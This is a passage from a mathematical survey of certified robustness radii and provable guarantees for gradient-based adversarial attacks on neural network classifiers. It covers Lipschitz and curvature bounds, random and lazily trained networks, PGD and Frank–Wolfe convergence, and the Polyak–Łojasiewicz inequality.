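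$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+\int_0^1\langle\nabla f(x+\tau\delta),\delta\rangle\,d\tau\ \ge\ f(x)-L_R\lVert\delta\rVert_p.$$

The inequality is Hölder's. The label therefore cannot change until $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ reaches either $R$ or $f(x)/L_R$, and choosing the best $R$ gives

$$r(x)\ \ge\ \max_{R>0}\ \min\Big\{R,\ \frac{f(x)}{L_R}\Big\}.$$

The proof doesn't assume convexity because it allows for the worst case, in which $f$ falls at the maximum rate $L_R$ the whole way, and curvature can't make $f$ fall faster than that. The bound is exact for linear classifiers.

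A larger $R$ covers more perturbations but may include steeper parts of $f$. Hein and Andriushchenko argue against using one constant for the whole space, because a good classifier barely changes within large regions but changes sharply between them, and the sharp changes would determine the constant. The guarantee from a local constant can also be loose. For their kernel classifier on MNIST, the guaranteed distance averaged 0.045, while the adversarial examples they found were 3.12 away on average. They attribute the weak guarantee mostly to a crude estimate of $L_R$.

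### Dividing by the gradient plus a curvature term

*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) replaces $L_R$ with $\lVert g\rVert_q+\frac R2K_R$, where $K_R$ is the largest norm of the input Hessian within distance $R$ of $x$. The factor of one half appears because points on the segment from $x$ to the perturbed input are, on average, half as far from $x$ as the perturbed input is.

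If the gradient has Lipschitz constant $\beta$ in the $L_2$ norm, the best radius has a closed form. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, solve $f(x)-\lVert g\rVert_2s-\frac\beta2s^2=0$ for the step length $s$ and obtain

$$r(x)\ \ge\ \frac{2f(x)}{\lVert g\rVert_2+\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert_2^2+2\beta f(x)}}.$$

They also point out that one of the two points in the Lipschitz condition can stay fixed at $x$, which often permits a smaller constant.

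Only downward curvature can reduce the certified radius, so the formula still holds with $\kappa$ in place of $\beta$ if $\nabla^2f\succeq-\kappa I$. If $f$ is convex, we can take $\kappa=0$, and the certified radius becomes the full tangent distance $m(x)$.

Curvature information improves on a plain Lipschitz bound when the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) show that the gradient-based bound is tighter than the Lipschitz bound for $\varepsilon\le2(L-\lVert g\rVert_2)/\beta$. They also give a bound that uses the Hessian at $x$ and a Lipschitz constant $H$ for the Hessian, and it improves on the gradient-based bound for $\varepsilon\le3(\beta-\lambda)/H$. Here $\lambda$ is the strongest downward curvature at $x$, or zero if there is none.

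They tested it on a small tanh network that steers a simulated quadrotor, using a verifier that splits the input region into pieces until its bounds are tight enough. At a tolerance of 0.01, the extra information cut the number of pieces from about 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At 0.001, it still cut the number of pieces by almost three quarters but saved only 24 of the 555 seconds.

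All these formulas require a bound on curvature over the whole region, not just at $x$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derive similar lower and upper bounds from the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian at $x$, explicitly assuming that the loss is locally quadratic. In the earlier logistic example, the loss's curvature rises from 1.8 at the image to 25 at the decision boundary, so this assumption fails. Both of their bounds give a distance of 0.78, but the boundary is 0.4 away. Using a curvature of 25 throughout gives a valid lower bound of 0.23.

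Leaving out the gradient term causes a different failure. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published certificate by Walter and colleagues that omits this term. In a two-class example, no perturbation shorter than 0.0299 should raise the loss by more than 0.0001 according to the certificate, but one of length 0.01 raises it by 0.00232. The slope there is about 0.23, so the correct radius is roughly 0.0004.

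The corrected certificate keeps the gradient and bounds the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the last layer's input features by $D^2/4$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two classes' output weight vectors. The bound follows from the variance formula for the cross-entropy's Hessian, because a quantity confined to an interval of length $D$ has a variance of at most $D^2/4$. The resulting radius is in feature space and must still be divided by a Lipschitz constant for all the layers below to give a radius in pixel space.

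### Making the certification problem convex

Singla and Feizi look for the nearest point $x'$ with $f(x')=0$. The decision boundary can have any shape, so this is a hard problem. They replace the constraint with a price $\eta$ on $f$:

$$d(\eta)=\min_{x'}\Big[\tfrac12\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+\eta f(x')\Big].$$

At the nearest boundary point, the bracket equals $\frac12r(x)^2$ for every $\eta$, so its minimum $d(\eta)$ cannot exceed that value. Every $\eta$ with $d(\eta)>0$ therefore certifies a radius of $\sqrt{2d(\eta)}$, and the largest $d(\eta)$ gives the best certificate. The minimum must be global, because a poor local minimum would overstate $d(\eta)$ and therefore the certified radius.

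Two-sided bounds on the Hessian remove this risk. Suppose that $mI\preceq\nabla^2f\preceq MI$ everywhere, where the constant $m$ is negative and $M$ is positive. The bracket has Hessian $I+\eta\nabla^2f$, which has no negative eigenvalue for

$$-\frac1M\le\eta\le-\frac1m.$$

For these multipliers, the problem is convex in $x'$ even though $f$ is not, because the squared distance supplies the missing curvature, as it does in the penalized attack of Sinha and colleagues. Negative multipliers are useless here because the bracketed expression is already negative at $x'=x$, so the bound on downward curvature, $m$, is the one that matters.

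The certificate is exact if the minimizer for the best Lagrange multiplier lies on the decision boundary, and that minimizer is then the closest adversarial example for that class. This happens if the nearest boundary point $x^*$ satisfies $|m|\,r(x)\le\lVert\nabla f(x^*)\rVert_2$, because the multiplier that makes $x^*$ stationary then falls in the range where the Lagrangian is convex. Singla and Feizi counted how often their certificate was exact for fully connected sigmoid networks on MNIST, with and without a penalty on the curvature bound during training.

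| Layers | Curvature penalty | Accuracy | Exact certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 98.77% | 2.24% |
| 2 | yes | 98.30% | 44.17% |
| 3 | no | 98.52% | 0.12% |
| 3 | yes | 97.60% | 22.59% |
| 4 | no | 98.22% | 0.01% |
| 4 | yes | 95.24% | 19.53% |

For networks trained in the ordinary way, the method weakens quickly with depth. The average certified radius was 0.485 with two layers, 0.069 with three and 0.0045 with four. The computed curvature bound multiplies the norms of successive weight matrices, so it soon far exceeds the largest curvature measured on the test images. ReLU networks have no finite $m$ and $M$ because their slopes jump.

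The same idea gives the worst perturbation within an $L_2$ budget $\rho$. The attacker minimizes $f(x')+\frac\eta2(\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2-\rho^2)$, which is convex in $x'$ for $\eta\ge-m$. If the solution for the best $\eta$ lies exactly at distance $\rho$, no perturbation within the budget makes $f$ smaller, and the sign of $f$ there determines whether class $j$ can overtake class $y$. With $\rho=0.5$, the solution met this condition for every image on the penalized networks, for 5% on the ordinary two-layer network, and for none on the deeper ordinary ones. Singla and Feizi call this rate "attack success", but it is the share of images for which the attack finds a provably worst perturbation, whether or not that perturbation fools the network.

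### Proving that a short perturbation succeeds

An attack guarantee uses the other half of the smoothness bound. A straight step of length $s$ against the gradient brings $f$ down to at most $f(x)-s\lVert g\rVert_2+\frac\beta2s^2$. If $2\beta f(x)\le\lVert g\rVert_2^2$, this reaches zero, and Entesari and colleagues conclude that

$$r(x)\ \le\ \frac{2f(x)}{\lVert g\rVert_2+\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert_2^2-2\beta f(x)}}\ \le\ 2m(x).$$

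So one gradient step of at most twice the tangent distance provably succeeds. The condition fails if the gradient is too small relative to the margin and the curvature bound $\beta$, which can easily happen when $\beta$ is a loose estimate.

Entesari and colleagues computed both kinds of bound for a six-layer network that they trained on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty. Its accuracy was 56.19%. At an $L_2$ budget of $36/255$, certificates covered 47.16% of the test images and attack guarantees covered 6.45%. Together, these bounds place the accuracy under the best possible attack between 47.16% and 49.74%. Their PGD attack reduced accuracy to 48.46%, which is a tighter upper limit than the guarantees gave.

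In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert study the related question of how often an attack succeeds if it can move only within a subspace $V$ of the input space. Their motivation is attacks that use only the classifier's outputs and try a limited number of directions. They cite one that changed 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of the about 150,000 in ImageNet images and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

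The classifier has two classes and predicts the sign of $f$. The fooling rate $\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)$ is the share of positively classified inputs that some perturbation in $V$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ moves into the target region $C=\{f\le0\}$.

The simplest theorem allows perturbations in any direction and assumes that $\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2\ge b>0$ throughout the region where $f>0$. Moving against the gradient then lowers $f$ by at least $b$ per unit of distance, so $r(x)\le f(x)/b$. The theorem needs neither convexity nor a curvature bound, but no smooth $f$ can satisfy its assumption if the region is bounded, because $f$ then has a maximum inside the region, where its gradient is zero.

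The subspace theorem relaxes this condition and adds two others:

- **Strong gradients.** $\lVert\nabla f(X)\rVert_2\ge b$ for all but a share $\gamma$ of the positive inputs.
- **Lipschitz gradients.** $f$ is $\beta$-smooth.
- **Alignment.** The projection of the unit gradient onto $V$ has length at least $\alpha$, except with probability $\zeta$.

For every budget $\varepsilon\le\alpha b/\beta$, the fooling rate, averaged over $V$ if the subspace is random, then satisfies

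$$\mathbb E_V[\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)]\ \ge\ \Pr\Big(m(X)\le\frac{\alpha\varepsilon}2\Big)-\zeta-\gamma,$$

where $X$ is a random positive input. The proof is the one-step argument again, with the gradient projected onto $V$. The slope available to the attack shrinks by the factor $\alpha$, and allowing for curvature costs another factor of two. A random $k$-dimensional subspace has $\alpha$ of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so 48 random directions out of CIFAR-10's 3,072 capture about an eighth of the gradient's length. The attack then needs about eight times the budget that the theorem requires with all directions available.

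The ball counterexample shows why the limit $\varepsilon\le\alpha b/\beta$ is needed. Take $f(x)=(\lVert x\rVert_2^2-1)/2$, so that $C$ is the unit ball. In two dimensions, let $V$ be the horizontal direction and start from $x=(10,2)$. The gradient is almost horizontal, with $\alpha=0.98$, and without the limit the one-step argument would imply success within a distance of 10.3. But every horizontal move leaves the second coordinate at 2, so it misses the ball. This $f$ is strongly convex and has a Lipschitz gradient, so the failure is not due to a lack of convexity.

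A companion theorem replaces smoothness with the assumption that the gradient changes by at most $\theta$ within a radius $R$. For $\varepsilon\le R$, it replaces $\alpha\varepsilon/2$ in the bound with $(\alpha-\theta/b)\varepsilon$, provided that $\alpha>\theta/b$. ReLU networks can meet this condition because it allows small jumps in the gradient, but Dohmatob and colleagues prove that they do only when the hidden layers are random or barely trained. To compare the bound with attacks on a trained network that separates handwritten 0s from 8s, they set $\theta=0$ and $R=\infty$, which treats the network as linear. The measured fooling rates exceeded the resulting predictions. This supports the tangent distance as a rough predictor but doesn't show that the trained network meets the theorem's conditions.

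### What convexity adds

The result that assumes convexity limits the attack. (It is in section 4.3 of the preprint of *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* and section 4.4 of the published version.) Suppose that $f$ is convex and differentiable on the whole space, and that the projection of the unit gradient onto $V$ is never longer than $\tilde\alpha$ in the positive region. Then, for every budget,

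$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\ \le\ \Pr\big(m(X)\le\tilde\alpha\varepsilon\big).$$

For the proof, take any $v$ in $V$ that reaches the target region. The tangent inequality for convex functions gives

$$0\ \ge\ f(x+v)\ \ge\ f(x)+\langle g,v\rangle\ \ge\ f(x)-\tilde\alpha\lVert g\rVert_2\lVert v\rVert_2,$$

and hence $\lVert v\rVert_2\ge m(x)/\tilde\alpha$. The preprint's proof considers only steps along the projected gradient, and the shortest successful step may point elsewhere, but the inequality above covers every $v$ and gives the same result. Dohmatob and colleagues call this a matching bound. With all directions available, the fooling rate lies between the share of inputs with $m\le\varepsilon/2$ and the share with $m\le\varepsilon$, apart from the $\gamma$ term and within the budget limit.

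The convex set here is $C$, the region the attacker wants to enter. The region containing the original inputs need not be convex, and in the ball example it isn't. Dohmatob and colleagues introduce the theorem as the case "where $C$ is convex", but its proof relies on the stronger condition that the function $f$ is convex. In the logistic example, $C$ is a half-space and therefore convex, but the score $p_y-\frac12$ is concave on the image's side of the boundary. With that score, the tangent distance is 2.73, and the theorem would wrongly exclude the successful perturbation of length 0.4.

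If $f$ is convex and $V$ is orthogonal to the gradient at $x$, no perturbation in $V$ succeeds, however large. The preprint states this result without the convexity condition, which the published version adds. Without this condition, the result can fail. For example, the gradient of $f(s,t)=1+s-t^2$ at the origin points along $s$, but moving by 1 along $t$ reaches the boundary.

### The same boundary from both sides

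All these bounds are easy to compare when the decision boundary is the unit sphere. For an input outside the sphere, at $\lVert x\rVert_2=2$, the convex function $f(x)=(\lVert x\rVert_2^2-1)/2$ gives $f=1.5$, $\lVert g\rVert_2=2$ and $\beta=1$. For an input inside it, at $\lVert x\rVert_2=0.2$, the concave function $f(x)=(1-\lVert x\rVert_2^2)/2$ gives $f=0.48$, $\lVert g\rVert_2=0.2$ and again $\beta=1$.

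| What the bound uses | Attack from outside | Attack from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound: local Lipschitz values | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Lower bound: Lipschitz gradient | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Lower bound: convexity added | 0.75 | does not apply |
| Lower bound: strong convexity, $\mu=1$ | 1.00 | does not apply |
| **True distance** | **1.00** | **0.80** |
| Upper bound: Lipschitz gradient | 1.00 | none |
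| Upper bound: uniformly strong gradients | 1.50 | none |

From outside, each added assumption brings the certificate closer to the true distance. From inside, the Lipschitz-gradient certificate is exact because $f$ curves downwards at the full rate $\beta$. Wrongly assuming convexity there would certify a radius of 2.4, three times the true distance. Both attack guarantees fail from inside, even though the boundary is closer, because the gradient is too small near the centre.

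The row for strong convexity comes from the same calculation as the others. If $f$ is $\mu$-strongly convex and $\beta$-smooth, and $2\beta f(x)\le\lVert g\rVert_2^2$, then

$$\frac{2f(x)}{\lVert g\rVert_2+\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert_2^2-2\mu f(x)}}\ \le\ r(x)\ \le\ \frac{2f(x)}{\lVert g\rVert_2+\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert_2^2-2\beta f(x)}}.$$

Under this reading, strong Lipschitz-convexity of the score therefore gives both lower and upper bounds on the distance, and these are equal when $\mu=\beta$, as they are for the ball. If $2\mu f(x)>\lVert g\rVert_2^2$, the lower paraboloid never reaches zero, so no perturbation within the region succeeds.

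The gain is negligible for a class probability on the CIFAR-10 image box, where $\mu$ is at most 0.0026. For example, if the score is $p_y-\frac12$, with $p_y=0.8$ and a gradient of length 0.5, convexity alone would certify a radius of 0.600, and the largest possible $\mu$ would raise it to 0.601.

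## What can be proved about gradient attacks without convexity?

A single gradient step provably changes a two-class network's prediction if the output is small and the gradient is large at the original input, and the gradient changes little nearby. The proof doesn't use convexity. Researchers have shown that these conditions hold for several kinds of network with random weights, and for networks whose weights barely moved during training. Attacks that take many steps, with a limit on the total change to the input, are usually guaranteed only to reach a point where following the gradient gives no further improvement. That point may or may not be an adversarial example.

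### Small output, large gradient, slow variation

Let $f$ be the network's single output, whose sign is the predicted class, and suppose that $f(x)>0$. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel use two positive constants, $a$ and $C$, and show that

$$f(x)\le a,\qquad\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2\ge C,\qquad\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert_2\le\frac C3\ \text{ whenever }\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\frac{2a}C.$$

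The argument is simplest for gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent approaches as its steps shrink to zero. By the triangle inequality, every point $x'$ in the ball of radius $2a/C$ satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')\rVert_2\ge\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2-\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert_2\ge C-\frac C3=\frac{2C}3.$$

The path therefore can't stall inside the ball, and $f$ falls by at least $2C/3$ per unit of length. A path of length $2a/C$ that starts at the centre can't leave the ball, so over that length $f$ falls by at least

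$$\frac{2a}C\cdot\frac{2C}3=\frac{4a}3>a.$$

Since $f$ was at most $a$ at the start, it is negative by the end.

One straight step of the same length also works. Write $g=\nabla f(x)$ and $s=2a/C$, and add up the slope along the step:

$$f\Big(x-s\frac g{\lVert g\rVert_2}\Big)=f(x)-\int_0^s\Big\langle\nabla f\Big(x-\tau\frac g{\lVert g\rVert_2}\Big),\frac g{\lVert g\rVert_2}\Big\rangle d\tau.$$

The inner product is $\lVert g\rVert_2$ at $\tau=0$ and can drop by at most $C/3$, so it stays at or above $2C/3$. The new output is then at most $a-4a/3=-a/3$.

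These inequalities limit how much the gradient changes but not which way $f$ curves. For example, $f(s,t)=1+3s+0.3(s^2-t^2)$ curves upwards along $s$ and downwards along $t$, so it is neither convex nor concave on any ball. At the origin, $a=1$ and $C=3$. Within the radius of $2/3$, the gradient changes by at most 0.4, and the argument allows a change of up to 1. One step of length $2/3$ lowers $f$ to $-0.87$.

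Any fraction below one half works in place of one third, with the same radius. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version. If a step changes the tangent approximation of $f$ by $\eta$, the approximation's error is at most $|\eta|$ times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length. The lemma requires the gradient to exist only almost everywhere, so it covers ReLU networks.

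A smoothness constant $\beta$ guarantees slow variation if $6a\beta\le C^2$. This condition resembles the one in the previous section for a one-step attack to succeed, but with a larger constant. Slow variation can also hold when no finite $\beta$ exists, provided the jumps in the gradient are small.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of score. In the earlier logistic example, if the score is the logit difference, the argument guarantees that a step of 0.8, twice the true distance, succeeds. If the score is $p_y-\frac12$, the gradient grows too much on the way to the boundary to satisfy the slow-variation condition, so the argument no longer applies, although the attack moves in the same direction and still succeeds.

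### Networks with random weights

A random linear function shows why these conditions are plausible in high dimensions. Let $f(x)=w^\top x$, where the $d$ entries of $w$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, and scale the input so that $\lVert x\rVert_2=\sqrt d$. Then $|f(x)|$ is typically about 1 and the gradient $w$ has length about 1, so a step of length about 1 reaches the boundary. That is $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image. Daniely and Mehalel point out that a random linear function requires a perturbation of this order, so this size is essentially the smallest possible. Extending the argument to a random network requires showing that the network is close enough to linear.

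A network with random weights hasn't learned anything. In these theorems, an adversarial example is a nearby input that receives the other label, whether or not the first label was correct.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers ReLU networks of constant depth in which the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's goes to zero as $d$ grows. With probability approaching 1, gradient flow changes the sign of the output within a distance of $\lVert x\rVert_2/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows only that the gradient's norm stays large throughout a ball around $x$. That is enough for gradient flow, which follows the gradient as it turns, but for a single straight step, the gradient's direction must also stay nearly constant.

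Bubeck and colleagues proved the one-step result for two-layer networks of the form

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^ka_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell^\top x),$$

where $k$ is the width, each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each $w_\ell$ is a random vector of length about 1. For a smooth activation $\psi$, each unit adds curvature along its own $w_\ell$, with a random sign, and these contributions largely cancel. The result is a Hessian of size about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, while the output and the gradient are both of order 1. The gradient therefore barely changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt d$, and the attack needs a distance of only about 1.

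The random signs make $-f$ exactly as likely as $f$, so these networks have no tendency towards convexity or concavity. The attack succeeds because the curvature is small, whatever its sign.

A ReLU network has no such Hessian at its kinks, so Bubeck and colleagues directly bound how much the gradient changes when units switch on or off. In a rough calculation for $d=3{,}072$, a step of length 2 in a fixed direction rotates the input by at most about two degrees. This switches about 1.1% of the units and changes the gradient by about 15% of its length, well below one third. The theorem must cover all directions at once, including ones that depend on the weights, which requires a width between about $d\log^2d$ and about $\exp(d^{0.24})$. With a smooth activation, any large width that is subexponential in $d$ works.

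*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to any constant depth. The proof bounds the gradient's change layer by layer, and the difficulty of each bound depends mostly on the narrowest earlier layer. The widths can differ greatly, as long as the narrowest layer's width exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the widest's. The guaranteed perturbation is still proportional to $\lVert x\rVert_2/\sqrt d$, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. The paper also proves that some limit on depth is unavoidable, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows polynomially with $d$ can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

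Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, show that limits on maximum width are unnecessary, and they allow the layers of a fixed-depth network to grow at any rate. They prove that the network is nearly linear along the line that the attack follows, rather than controlling the gradient throughout a ball. This is difficult because the line depends on the same weights as the network. They therefore separate the part of the first weight matrix that determines the hidden units' inputs at $x$ from the part that acts at right angles to $x$, which is still random. Repeating this at every layer lets them compare the outputs before and after the step.

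Their step is longer than $\lVert x\rVert_2/\sqrt d$ by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly, and its success probability goes to 1. The activation need not be smooth or even Lipschitz, but the input must have the right scale. For example, if the activation is $\max(0,t-1)$ and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$, then with high probability every hidden unit outputs zero, so the gradient is zero and a small perturbation does not change the network's output.

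Daniely and Mehalel prove the result for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. The depth is constant, and the number of channels, or values per position, must not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation must have a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU. If no input entry exceeds 1 in absolute value and there are enough positions, one gradient step of bounded length changes the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. When most entries are also well away from zero, this length is again of order $\lVert x\rVert_2/\sqrt d$.

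### Networks that barely move during training

Very wide networks can fit their training data while each unit's weights hardly change, which theorists call lazy training. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) study two-layer ReLU networks of width $m$ in which every hidden unit's weight vector is within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its random starting value, for a constant $C_0$. They fix the output weights and scale the input to length 1.

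They prove each part of the argument for these networks. The output is bounded by a constant, and the gradient is at least $\sqrt d/4$ long and changes by much less than $\sqrt d$ within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$. The main step is to show that training can switch at most about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ units on or off at $x$, which is too few to change the gradient much.

For a given input, the result holds with high probability simultaneously for all weights within the allowed distance of their starting values. It therefore applies regardless of the training data or algorithm, including adversarial training, as long as the weights stay within that distance.

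In the table, $d$ is the number of input values, and the relative perturbation is its $L_2$ length divided by that of the input.

| Result | Depth | Width | Relative perturbation | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham, ReLU | constant | each layer much narrower than the last | $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithms | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth | two layers | subexponential in $d$ | order $1/\sqrt d$ | one |
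| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU | two layers | about $d\log^2d$ to $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | order $1/\sqrt d$ | one |
| Bartlett and colleagues, ReLU | constant | narrowest layer above a power of the log of the widest | order $1/\sqrt d$ | one |
| Montanari and Wu, general | constant | any growing width | slightly above $1/\sqrt d$ | one |
| Daniely and Mehalel, smooth convolutional | constant | limited growth in channels | order $1/\sqrt d$ for typical inputs | one |
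| Wang, Ullah and colleagues, lazily trained ReLU | two layers | $d^{2.4}$ to order $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | order $1/\sqrt d$ | one |

These results are asymptotic, and the constants matter at realistic sizes. For lazy training on 28 × 28 images, the lower limit on width, $d^{2.4}$, is about 8.8 million hidden units. If the unspecified constant in the upper limit were 1, no width would meet both limits until $d$ reached about 3 million.

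The explicit constants in the proof for convolutional networks allow a step of length up to 1.2 million for a network with three convolutional layers and a softplus activation shifted to pass through the origin. An input with entries between $-1$ and 1 would need more than a trillion entries to be longer than that. The true distance is probably far shorter, because little effort went into keeping the constants small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a small perturbation for inputs of ordinary size.

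### Repeated steps within a budget

PGD searches for the highest loss within a perturbation budget, where the loss can have many local maxima. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that PGD finds one of them for a two-layer softplus network with random weights, when it maximizes the squared error over an $L_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The result requires a width of at least order $d^{5/2}$ and an error that stays between two positive constants throughout the ball. With a small enough step size $\eta$, PGD gets within a distance of order $\sqrt\eta$ of a local maximum in order $\eta^{-2}$ steps. The gradient doesn't vanish inside the ball, so the attack reaches the surface, where saddle points don't stall it.

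The step size must be below $\varepsilon^2$, so a budget of 0.1 gives a bound of more than 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. The budget must also shrink like $1/(\log m)^2$ as the width $m$ grows. Deng and colleagues scale the weights as Bubeck and colleagues do, and with this scaling, changing the output's sign typically takes a distance of order 1. In wide networks, the theorem of Deng and colleagues therefore covers budgets too small to change the sign for most inputs.

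A local maximum can still be the best point in an $L_2$ budget without any concavity. Suppose that the loss $J$ is $\beta$-smooth and that the attack has stopped at a perturbation $\delta^*$ on the surface of the ball, where the gradient points straight outwards. Then $\nabla J(x+\delta^*)=\lambda\delta^*$ with $\lambda=\lVert\nabla J(x+\delta^*)\rVert_2/\varepsilon$. Every allowed $\delta$ satisfies $\langle\delta^*,\delta-\delta^*\rangle\le-\frac12\lVert\delta-\delta^*\rVert_2^2$, because the ball's surface curves away from its tangent plane. The smoothness bound then gives

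$$J(x+\delta)\le J(x+\delta^*)-\frac{\lambda-\beta}2\lVert\delta-\delta^*\rVert_2^2.$$

If the final gradient is longer than $\beta\varepsilon$, then $\lambda>\beta$ and $\delta^*$ is the only global maximum. The ball's curvature compensates for the score's lack of concavity, as the distance penalty did for Sinha and colleagues. An $L_\infty$ ball has flat faces, so a large gradient doesn't give the same guarantee. For example, on the square where $s$ and $t$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, the score $10s+t^2+0.1t$ has a local maximum of 10.9 at $(1,-1)$ and a higher one of 11.1 at $(1,1)$. Making the slope along $s$ steeper doesn't remove the lower maximum.

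Frank–Wolfe attacks avoid projection. At each step, they find the point in the budget that maximises the linear approximation to the attack objective at the current iterate, then move part of the way towards it. The increase in that approximation from moving all the way is the Frank–Wolfe gap $G(x_k)$, which is the same as the $c(x_k)$ that Wang and colleagues used to measure attack convergence. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures convergence with this gap rather than the gradient alone because an attack can finish on the edge of the budget while the gradient still points outwards.

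Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, proves that the smallest gap found so far shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps if the gradient is Lipschitz. Let $D$ be the $L_2$ diameter of the budget. Moving a fraction $\tau$ of the way gains at least $\tau G-\frac{\tau^2}2\beta D^2$, so with the best choice of $\tau$, a step gains at least $G^2/(2\beta D^2)$ when $G\le\beta D^2$. The total gain can't exceed $h_0$, the difference between the highest loss in the budget and the starting loss. Large gaps therefore can't persist, and

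$$\min_{k\le t}G(x_k)\le\frac{\max\{2h_0,\beta D^2\}}{\sqrt{t+1}}.$$

*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) applies this rate to attacks, although it prints $D$ where the bound should have $D^2$. It also notes that the rate improves to $1/t$ for strongly convex budgets such as an $L_2$ ball, but not for an $L_\infty$ ball. The diameter of an $L_\infty$ ball is large, $2\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so at $\varepsilon=0.031$ on CIFAR-10, $D^2$ is about 12. With $\beta=h_0=1$, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only after about 14,000 steps.

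A gap of zero means only that the attack has reached a stationary point, where the classifier may still be correct. The rate also doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose losses lack a Lipschitz gradient.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Fast convergence to a global minimum doesn't require strong convexity. Let $F$ be a score that the attack lowers, with lowest value $F^*$. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality requires a constant $\mu>0$ such that

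$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla F(x)\rVert_2^2\ge\mu\big(F(x)-F^*\big).$$

The gradient must therefore be long wherever the score is far above its minimum, so every stationary point is a global minimum. If $F$ is also $\beta$-smooth, a gradient step of size $1/\beta$ lowers $F$ by at least $\lVert\nabla F\rVert_2^2/(2\beta)$, and the inequality gives

$$F(x_{k+1})-F^*\le\Big(1-\frac\mu\beta\Big)\big(F(x_k)-F^*\big).$$

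The factor is the same as for a strongly convex function. Strong convexity implies the PL inequality, but the converse is false because the PL inequality allows flat directions. Ordinary ReLU classifiers have such directions, so they are not strongly convex.

It also limits how far an attack has to travel. Along gradient flow, $\sqrt{F-F^*}$ falls by at least $\sqrt{\mu/2}$ per unit of length, so the path from a score of $F_0$ down to $F_1$ is no longer than

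$$\sqrt{\frac2\mu}\Big(\sqrt{F_0-F^*}-\sqrt{F_1-F^*}\Big).$$

In the logistic example, the targeted cross-entropy $-\log p_t$ starts at 4.02, equals 0.69 at the decision boundary, and has greatest lower bound $F^*=0$. Between the start and the boundary, it satisfies the inequality with $\mu=12$, despite being flat in all directions but one. The distance bound is 0.48, close to the true distance of 0.4. With $\beta=25$, the convergence rate guarantees success within three gradient steps, although two are enough.

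A class probability that varies can't satisfy the inequality on the whole space. If it did, following the gradient uphill would increase $\sqrt{p-p^*}$ at a steady rate, where $p^*$ is the lowest value, and push $p$ above 1. On a ball of radius $r$, the same argument gives $\mu\le2/r^2$, the limit found earlier for strong convexity, so this assumption also has to be local. Because the standard theorem doesn't account for the attack's budget, the minimum may lie outside the region where the attack is allowed to move.

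Designers can build the inequality into a network. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) does this by applying a quadratic function to the output of an invertible map $\mathcal G$ that neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than fixed factors. Let $F(x)=\frac12\lVert\mathcal G(x)\rVert_2^2$. If $\mathcal G$ shrinks no distance below $m$ times its original length, the gradient of $F$ has length at least $m\lVert\mathcal G(x)\rVert_2$, so the inequality holds with $\mu=m^2$, even though $F$ need not be convex. These networks are meant to model loss functions that are easy to minimize, not to classify images, and ordinary classifier training does not enforce the inequality.

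### From random weights to trained ones

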